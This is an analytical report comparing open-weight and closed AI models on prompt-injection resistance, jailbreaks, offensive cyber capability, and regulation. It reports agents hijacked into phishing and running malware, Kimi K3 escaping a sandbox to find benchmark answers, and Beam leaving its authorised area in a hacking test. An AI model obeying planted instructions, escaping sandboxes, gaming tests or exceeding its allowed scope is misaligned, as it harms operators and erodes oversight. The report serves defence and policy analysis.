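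All the models in CAISI's September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek and US models are now out of date. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the comparison covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

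CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

This compared countries more than it compared open and closed models, because gpt-oss is open-weight too. The announcement was also partly promotional, with the US Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the DeepSeek weights ran locally. The results therefore don't cover any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service.

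Newer open models do much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. It covered every combination of four attacker tasks and three places to hide the attacker's instructions. For each combination, it picked the most effective of 31 public attacks against the model being tested and tried it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

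CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, on a single attacker task. GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open models but fewer than the US closed ones. The closed models ran with the classifiers and other protections their developers add to the public versions, while the open ones ran without any, as they do by default when self-hosted. Some of the closed models' lead may therefore come from protections a self-hoster could partly reproduce.

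In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared 11 open-weight models in Reflection's own harness, using two sets of office-style tasks. The attack was a fixed message made to look as if it came from the user. The table shows how often it succeeded against seven of the models, with and without a short policy in the prompt telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them.

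| Model | First set, no policy | First set, policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

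Open models differ greatly, and the 2025 order has reversed, with a US model near the bottom and a DeepSeek model at the top. Adding a few sentences to the harness also helped every model that had much room to improve, and it reduced task completion by at most 5 percentage points for the models shown. An operator choosing an open controller should look up results for that model, because open-weight status is a poor guide to how easily a model can be hijacked.

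Each figure for the first set comes from 949 attempts, so a zero does not rule out a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, even against this one message. Real attackers also adapt. In January 2025, CAISI and its British counterpart developed attacks specifically for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the success rate rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81%. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

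Closed models can also be hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of those models are closed, although the open models were generally among the more vulnerable.

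At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The true risk per attempt is probably lower, because the competitors could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually can't. Still, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and that the targets included a closed product, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection, which would mean a failure rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI used a different test, so this figure can't be compared with those in the table.

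The planning gap affects hijacking less than it affects mistakes. A hijacking does harm only if two things happen:

P(harm) = P(agent follows the instruction) × P(agent completes it)

Planning ability seems to have little effect on the first factor. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded only slightly less often against models that scored higher on hard science questions. The correlation between score and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack.

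Weak planning lowers the second factor, but mainly for complicated attacks. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, the success rate was low for an attack that required the agent to email out five large files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. But the testers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, a single action that can give an attacker control of the computer. A weak controller is therefore still dangerous if it has permission to run code.

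### Setting limits outside the model

Restricting an agent's permissions is more reliable than putting a policy in its prompt, because the model may not follow the policy but cannot take an action it lacks permission for. If the subagents that read menus have no email tool, a hidden instruction to email the guest list fails regardless of which model reads it. If the payment tool rejects anything above $300, the controller cannot make a $3,000 payment, even if it is confused or hijacked. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining its next step.

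The harness should set these permissions, because even the best controllers in Xiong and colleagues' test gave their subagents more access than they needed. The cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand go further, recommending that organisations never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and use them only for low-risk tasks, as summarised in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Many people already exceed these limits. Zhu and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of users connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to their email, calendars and files within weeks of its release.

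Permissions can't prevent harm from actions that the agent needs for its job. In one competition scenario, an attack made an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An email assistant has to be able to do both, so only a later check could catch this.

A sandbox limits the damage if the operator configures it properly. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) describes how Kimi K3 reached the internet during a test by the start-up Frontier Security and found the benchmark's answers on GitHub. Frontier Security blamed the model's missing guardrails, while AISI blamed the tester's configuration. Whichever explanation is right, the sandbox should block outside connections unless the task needs them, because a model may use any route left open. When Gray Swan gave Beam a hacking exercise that it could solve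 only by leaving the authorised area, Beam left in four of five runs. It never left when it could solve the exercise inside.

Human approval works best at a few important points. In SemaClaw, the harness itself stops before a high-risk action and waits for the user's permission. Andon Labs, which is testing Beam as the manager of an office vending business, also keeps its spending caps and its approval of bank transfers outside the model. An operator could start by requiring approval for:

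1. The plan and the list of limits, before any subagent starts. This is the cheapest moment to catch an error that would otherwise reach all of them.
2. Payments, deletions, messages to new recipients, and running downloaded code.
3. Any request for more permissions, network access or computing power, and any change to the logs.

The log should let someone reconstruct how the controller went wrong as well as what the agent did:

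- the user's original request, word for word, and every version of the plan;
- the full instructions to each subagent and its full reply;
- every tool call with its settings and result, including calls that the harness blocked;
- the source of each piece of outside text, so that an investigator can trace a hijacking;
- the complete history from before the harness shortened it;
- the versions of the model and harness, and the host if there is one;
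- who approved which action.

The agent must not be able to edit this record, because an error or hijacking could then erase the evidence. The record must also be separate from the agent's final answer, since an attack in the competition could succeed only if it left that answer looking harmless.

Nobody can read all the logs of a busy agent. Dziemian and colleagues report that the length and complexity of agent logs seriously hinder human inspection. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Narrow automatic checks are more realistic. For the restaurant agent, a program could confirm that every instruction to a menu-reading subagent mentions nuts, and that the booking matches the date, party size and budget in the original request.

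### What open weights add to oversight

Open weights also make some kinds of oversight easier. An operator can host the model privately, so no customer data goes to the developer. It can also keep a fixed version, whereas the developer of a closed model may update or withdraw the version the operator tested. If the operator has stored the weights, harness and settings, it can rerun a failure from last year on exactly the same model.

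A self-hoster can also test whether its own changes to a model affect the model's safeguards. When Reflection tested compressed versions of Beam, the full version refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit version 89.7% and the 4-bit version 88.5%, so compression barely affected this safeguard. A customer of a closed service can measure refusals too, but usually can't tell whether the provider has changed the model's precision.

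Many open models show their full written reasoning, whereas Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading closed developers typically withhold their models' reasoning. When the reasoning is visible, an operator can have another model monitor it for signs of trouble. The results so far are uneven. In one of Reflection's tests, a monitoring model had to detect when a model had copied a planted answer because an authority figure endorsed it. The monitor scored about 0.9 out of 1 with Beam and between 0.5 and 0.6 with GLM-5.3-Flash. It did badly at detecting when either model had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user.

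Open weights also help outside researchers. Some safety research needs direct access to them, including part of the AISI Model Transparency team's work. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, with control over every setting. The competition's organisers published 95 successful attacks on the open model Qwen for others to study, which was fairly safe because none of them worked on any closed model.

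These advantages go mainly to operators with the skill and time to use them. A small company can't find out why its agent booked the wrong restaurant by inspecting billions of parameters. A model version that never changes also keeps its flaws, while the developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards for every customer at once when someone discovers a new attack. For a company without security staff, a closed model or a careful host is probably safer, unless its data has to stay in-house.

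### Misuse

Limits in the harness do not stop an operator who wants to do harm, because that operator controls the harness. The only remaining safeguards are the model's own refusals and whatever the provider adds.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on developing exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and on attacking a simulated company network. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. They published these findings four days before the planned release of its weights. Callahan (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that after the release, self-hosted copies also lacked the guardrails of a provider's service.

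The finding does not show how much better closed models would have done, because the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on.

Kimi K3 does refuse many other harmful requests. In Reflection's tests with a simulated malicious user, it went along with the harmful goal in 7.0% of agent runs, the second-lowest rate among 13 open models, compared with 47.0% for gpt-oss-120b. But those tests left out offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction, so a model could do well on them and still comply with requests where refusal matters most.

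GLM-5.2's results suggest one reason for such gaps. It refused most of 30 requests from CAISI that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a jailbreak. It refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks they gave it without stating a malicious purpose. Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so it is hard to determine from the task alone whether a model should help.

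Splitting a task among subagents makes its purpose harder to recognise, because each subagent may be given only a technical subtask without being told what it is for. A provider that monitors the whole account has a better chance of recognising the pattern across subtasks, which is an advantage of closed and hosted models over private copies.

Weaker planning helps protect the public from long attacks, which need a controller that can keep going for many steps. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts. However, in its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, AISI cautions that it can't tell whether a model stalls because it plans badly or because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

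A malicious operator can also make up for some of a controller's weakness. Better harnesses, notes from past runs and repeated attempts improve a controller whatever its purpose, and a skilled attacker can do part of the planning. An attacker may need only one success, so a controller that fails nine times out of ten could still be useful to someone who can make ten attempts and doesn't mind being noticed. An honest company would probably reject a controller that failed that often.

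## Estimating how long before a dangerous capability is openly available

When a closed model first gains a dangerous capability, its developer can choose who uses it and monitor what they do. Those controls matter much less once an open model has the same capability. In the months between, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AISI calls this period "preparation time", and the people who run vulnerable systems need to know how much they have.

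The best evidence comes from tests of cyberattacks, because researchers can build a simulated network and record how far a model gets in attacking it. AISI warns that its results don't carry over to other capabilities, so the lag in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in other fields, such as biology.

### AISI's estimate

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

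The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest need only some technical background, and the hardest suit people with more than ten years in the field. With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four difficulty levels, although only eight tasks are at the hardest level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

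The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, mainly "The Last Ones", which targets the same small company network that Kimi K3 attacked. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

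The wider gap on long attacks fits the idea that open models are weaker at planning than at individual skills. Clark similarly suspects, in *Import AI 465*, that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. But AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and because a stall may reflect weak cyber skill as easily as weak planning. Each step depends on the one before, so a model that lacks a skill needed at step 12 will stop there however well it plans.

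The length of the window depends partly on why the model stalls. Attackers can make up for some bad planning, which would make the window shorter than the test suggests, but if the model lacks a skill, they may have to wait for a better open model.

AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than its estimate.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

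In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's average would have been about step 15 without that one completion.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome in the test would let an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

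Each of those tasks concerns a single flaw, so it probably needs less planning than an attack on a whole network. Kimi K3's zero on them therefore suggests that it lacked some cyber skill, however well it plans. That result doesn't show why the model stalled in the network, where it may have needed different skills.

### Epoch AI's estimate, and the Firefox result

In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months from an index that combines many cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the organisation's newsletter, give the scores behind it:

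| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April, to selected partners | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | By October | 171 |

The best open model, GLM-5.3, was a little better than GPT-5.4 and a little worse than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI measured the lag up to mid-October, but Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had released GLM-5.3's weights in late August. That release came five to six months after GPT-5.4, which is within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

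A Lyptus Research study, which The Decoder covered earlier in the year, put the lag at 5.7 months and found that the length of cyber tasks models can do had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that the best open model could do tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

Using more tokens can have a larger effect than that. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. On the trend in the same study, that equals ten months of progress. If open models gain as much, an attacker could make up the whole lag by using five times as many tokens. Lyptus measured this gain on a closed model, though, and an open model that gets stuck early might waste the extra tokens.

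Epoch AI also ran an experiment closer to real harm. Software developers often publish a security fix in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 try this on Firefox. It produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the model needed no human input, and the attacks could copy files from the computer of a Firefox user who opened a malicious page. The team worked offline in a sandbox and could not get the same result with Chrome.

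Claude Mythos Preview had already done similar work. Anthropic reported in June that the model built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Those attacks could run an attacker's code, which is more serious than reading files, so GLM-5.3 has not clearly caught up.

The gap of about four months between the two reports is a poor estimate of the lag. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for two months when Epoch AI published its result, and anyone could have tried the same thing in the meantime. Claude Mythos Preview may also have had the ability before June.

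### Three months or seven

The lag on The Last Ones varies widely depending on what counts as catching up. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it in full, as it notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Kimi K3 made the first reported completion by an open model in July, about three months later.

Reliability lags further. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten.

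| What counts as catching up | Closed model | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one completion in ten attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Three completions in ten | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3 fell short in July | More than 3 months |
| Six completions in ten | Newer Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Kimi K3 fell short in July | More than 2 months |
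| The average progress of Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

The middle two rows are minimums. They show how much time had passed by the July test, when the count was still running.

A single completion is also a weak basis for estimating the window. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, in which case a later model would have been the first open one to succeed. Luck could also explain why Kimi K3 succeeded once and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview three times. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur more than half the time. The best closed model in the joint test succeeded seven times. A difference that large between equally good models would occur only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 is almost certainly less reliable than that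 model.

The relevant row depends on the attacker. An unreliable model may be enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of badly defended companies, but not for someone who wants to enter one particular network without setting off an alarm. A small company should therefore plan around the three-month figure, while a well-defended one probably has longer.

Like the general lags, all of these look backward and are not forecasts.

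### Whether the gap keeps people safe

The months-long lag between open and closed models is reassuring only if open models are still too weak to do the harm in question. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Since late July, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download this model, which could sometimes break into such a network, for example one that a small restaurant chain uses for bookings and payments. The chain would be no safer if the best closed models were five years ahead instead of a few months.

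The simulation is easier than most real attacks because nobody defends the network, alerts have no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a way in. A restaurant chain with even basic monitoring might stop an attack like this. But targets differ in how much capability an attack requires, so open models will be able to attack some long before others.

An average lag is also a bad guide when closed models improve suddenly. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability. Open models following that trend from about six months behind would have needed about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. Within about four months, GLM-5.3 was only five points short of it on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that open models have been following the jump fairly closely.

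The next jump came quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no route in that anyone had planted. On December 1, it reported these results, with the models' safeguards switched off:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
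| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also quotes the head of AISI, who had expected the test to last much longer. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the network had no active defenders. Even so, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is far too large for an average lag to describe. A company that judged its defences by GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no warning of this change.

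Nobody knows when an open model will do the same. GPT-6 Astra existed by September, when the security company Irregular tested it. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. This is a planning assumption at best, because AISI says its July figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps. If it is right, about three months of the lag had already passed when AISI published the result.

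Another test of the same model had less alarming results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's network was also hardened, so evaluators evidently use "hardened" to mean different things. Defenders should check what a test network contained before deciding that their own is safer.

Evaluators usually examine closed models before release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but they often start testing open models only after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. If the assessment had uncovered a serious danger, nobody could have recalled the copies people had made in those three weeks.

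The newest models are the least tested. Epoch AI published its October estimate a week before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open models in Raschka's general comparison in December. AISI's report on Zero Energy covers three OpenAI models and no open ones. How far open models lag on that test is therefore unknown, and the lack of a result is not evidence that the lag is long.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure there was hardly any lag, although Z.ai published the scores itself and the model did less well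 at building attacks.

A two-week delay is very short. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's partners could use the two weeks to test their own systems, but companies outside the programme had no warning beyond its announcement.

**Misuse of closed models.** The window also depends on the safeguards on closed models working. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts. But some attackers will get help from a closed model before any open one can provide it, so for them the window is shorter or doesn't exist.

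Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people have exaggerated what happens once a dangerous capability is openly available. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 was already as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and that little had changed. In Lambert's view, even an accidental release of Claude Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

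Researchers then disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, during what some called "Black October". Lambert largely kept to the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

Lambert rightly says of the Firefox experiment that a working attack is only one part of a crime, since the attacker must still get victims to visit the page and profit from what the attack steals. The claim that GLM-5.3 had reached Claude Mythos Preview's level is weaker, because GLM-5.3 scores somewhat lower on Epoch AI's index.

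The October disclosures don't settle the question, because defenders who use AI to look for flaws would produce a wave of disclosures even if no criminal used AI. The number of successful attacks that used an open model would be more informative, but victims rarely know which model an attacker used.

### Whether defenders use the time

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt to use a preparation window. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own systems, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

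Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. By May 22, the numbers of serious flaws were:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 had skipped the checks because maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic says this is because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others have too much to do. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

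Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. If the 75 fixes represent six weeks of work, fixing all 1,357 flaws, including those not yet reported, would take more than two years at the same speed. That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, since maintainers usually have 90 days to respond and most of that time remained. But they would have to work several times faster to finish within a window of 4 to 7 months.

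In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic would not release the details. Keeping the details of unfixed flaws secret is normal, because publishing them would help attackers, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check progress. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated its public list of flaws only twice and that the data contained many discrepancies. VulnCheck still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

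Organisations that control their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to two reasons for the increase: better models, and the team's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false reports.

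Defenders also don't need the best model. Companies used the weaker but publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. An organisation outside Project Glasswing could therefore have started work in May.

Whether a defender finishes in time depends on more than the lag:

time to spare = lag − (time to get access + time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix)

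Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Those two stages take 59 days, which leaves the following for getting access to a closed model, finding the flaw and reporting it:

| Lag | Time left |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 32 days |
| 4 months | 63 days |
| 7 months | 154 days |

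A defender who waits a month for access would have almost no time left under the shortest estimate. Open-source maintainers with a long queue could easily use up the time allowed by even the longest estimate.

Installing fixes is probably the hardest stage to speed up. After the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, the programmer jyn argued that Project Glasswing was running out of time and that the remaining difficulty was getting fixes to users. Anthropic came to a similar view. When it expanded the project, it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and installing the fixes.

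The Firefox experiment shows why publishing a fix can increase the risk to users who haven't installed it. The 45-day convention dates from when working out an attack from a published fix took scarce expertise. GLM-5.3 did it for about $1,000, so the danger now begins when the fix appears in public code, before users can install it. A burst of fixes like Mozilla's in April also gives attackers more material to study, and people who delay their updates face most of the risk.

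Anthropic therefore recommends shipping fixes sooner after they are written, along with measures that do not depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, safer default settings and detailed logs. The restaurant chain could do all three without access to any AI model, and they would help it against both closed and open models.

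## Choosing rules that fit the gap

Governments can influence how much time defenders get and who can use a dangerous model in the meantime. As Clark points out, most ideas for doing this assume that a few companies control the strongest models and that a government can act through them. Once a strong model's weights are published, a government can no longer control its use that way. For any rule about agents, it therefore matters whether the rule still applies when the controller runs on someone's own server, and whether it depends on open models being months behind.

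Open models may well continue to lag behind proprietary ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought it most likely that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind. But the lag has already nearly vanished in competition mathematics, so a rule that depends on it could fail in one field while still working in others.

### Where a rule can act

| Where the rule acts | Closed controller | Hosted open controller | Self-hosted open controller | If the lag falls to zero |
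|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Yes, and after release too | Yes, but only once | Yes, but only once | Works if it covers open models and the developer obeys |
| Host | Yes | Yes | No | Weaker, because users can leave without losing ability |
| Company deploying the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company obeys the law | Works |
| Tools and services the agent uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works |
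| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Mainly for large models | Slows growth, but no longer protects a lead |

A regulator can order the developer of a closed model to change it at any time. For an open model, such an order is effective only before the weights go online, and a developer in another country may ignore it.

In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Such a rule would affect a small firm that rents Kimi K3 but not someone who runs a 30-billion-parameter model on a graphics card at home.

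A rule for the deploying company could require spending limits, human approval and logs, which work with any controller. It would not stop criminals.

Rules for tools and services do affect criminals to some extent. If a bank requires a second confirmation for every large payment, the requirement applies whichever model requested the payment and whether or not its operator is honest. The drawback is that honest customers have to confirm their large payments too.

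Controls on computing power mostly affect future models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting chip sales can slow a rival's training and limit how many copies of a large model the rival can run, but it can't remove a model from computers that already hold it.

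### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed, binding rules for "general-purpose" models. In practice, that means models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives developers of these models four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
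2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it.

Many open-weight models fail that test. A licence doesn't count as open source if it sets user-size thresholds or requires a commercial licence for certain uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, so the model almost certainly doesn't qualify. GLM-5.3-Flash is more likely to qualify because it has a standard MIT licence.

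The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission is reviewing that threshold. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of such models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A standard approximation shows which controllers the threshold is likely to catch:

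training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3 on that many would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the threshold. A model with 30 billion active parameters would have needed 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

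The threshold measures the computation that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to its ability. Distillation lets a developer build a more capable model with the same computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as open developers use it to catch up. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a small open developer could lose a larger share of its revenue than a large company.

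Two of the duties for systemic-risk models are a poor fit for open-weight models. The developer must protect the model against theft, which achieves nothing once anyone can download it. The developer must also report serious incidents, but it can't see what happens on other people's servers.

People who modify an open model mostly escape the developer's duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model may count as its provider, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, but removing a model's refusals takes far less.

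The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general rules for AI systems and models apply to them, and that a model's autonomy and tool use can count towards a finding of systemic risk. Since August, an agent that interacts with people has also had to disclose that it is an AI, so the restaurant agent must do so if it phones to book a table.

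Stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that amendments in July delayed these requirements. Companies that provide agents must also follow other EU laws, including those on data protection and product liability, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes.

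### US federal policy

No US federal law requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. In a 2024 report for President Biden, the Commerce Department found no need to restrict open models for the time being, according to Fortune (2024).

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), sets up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

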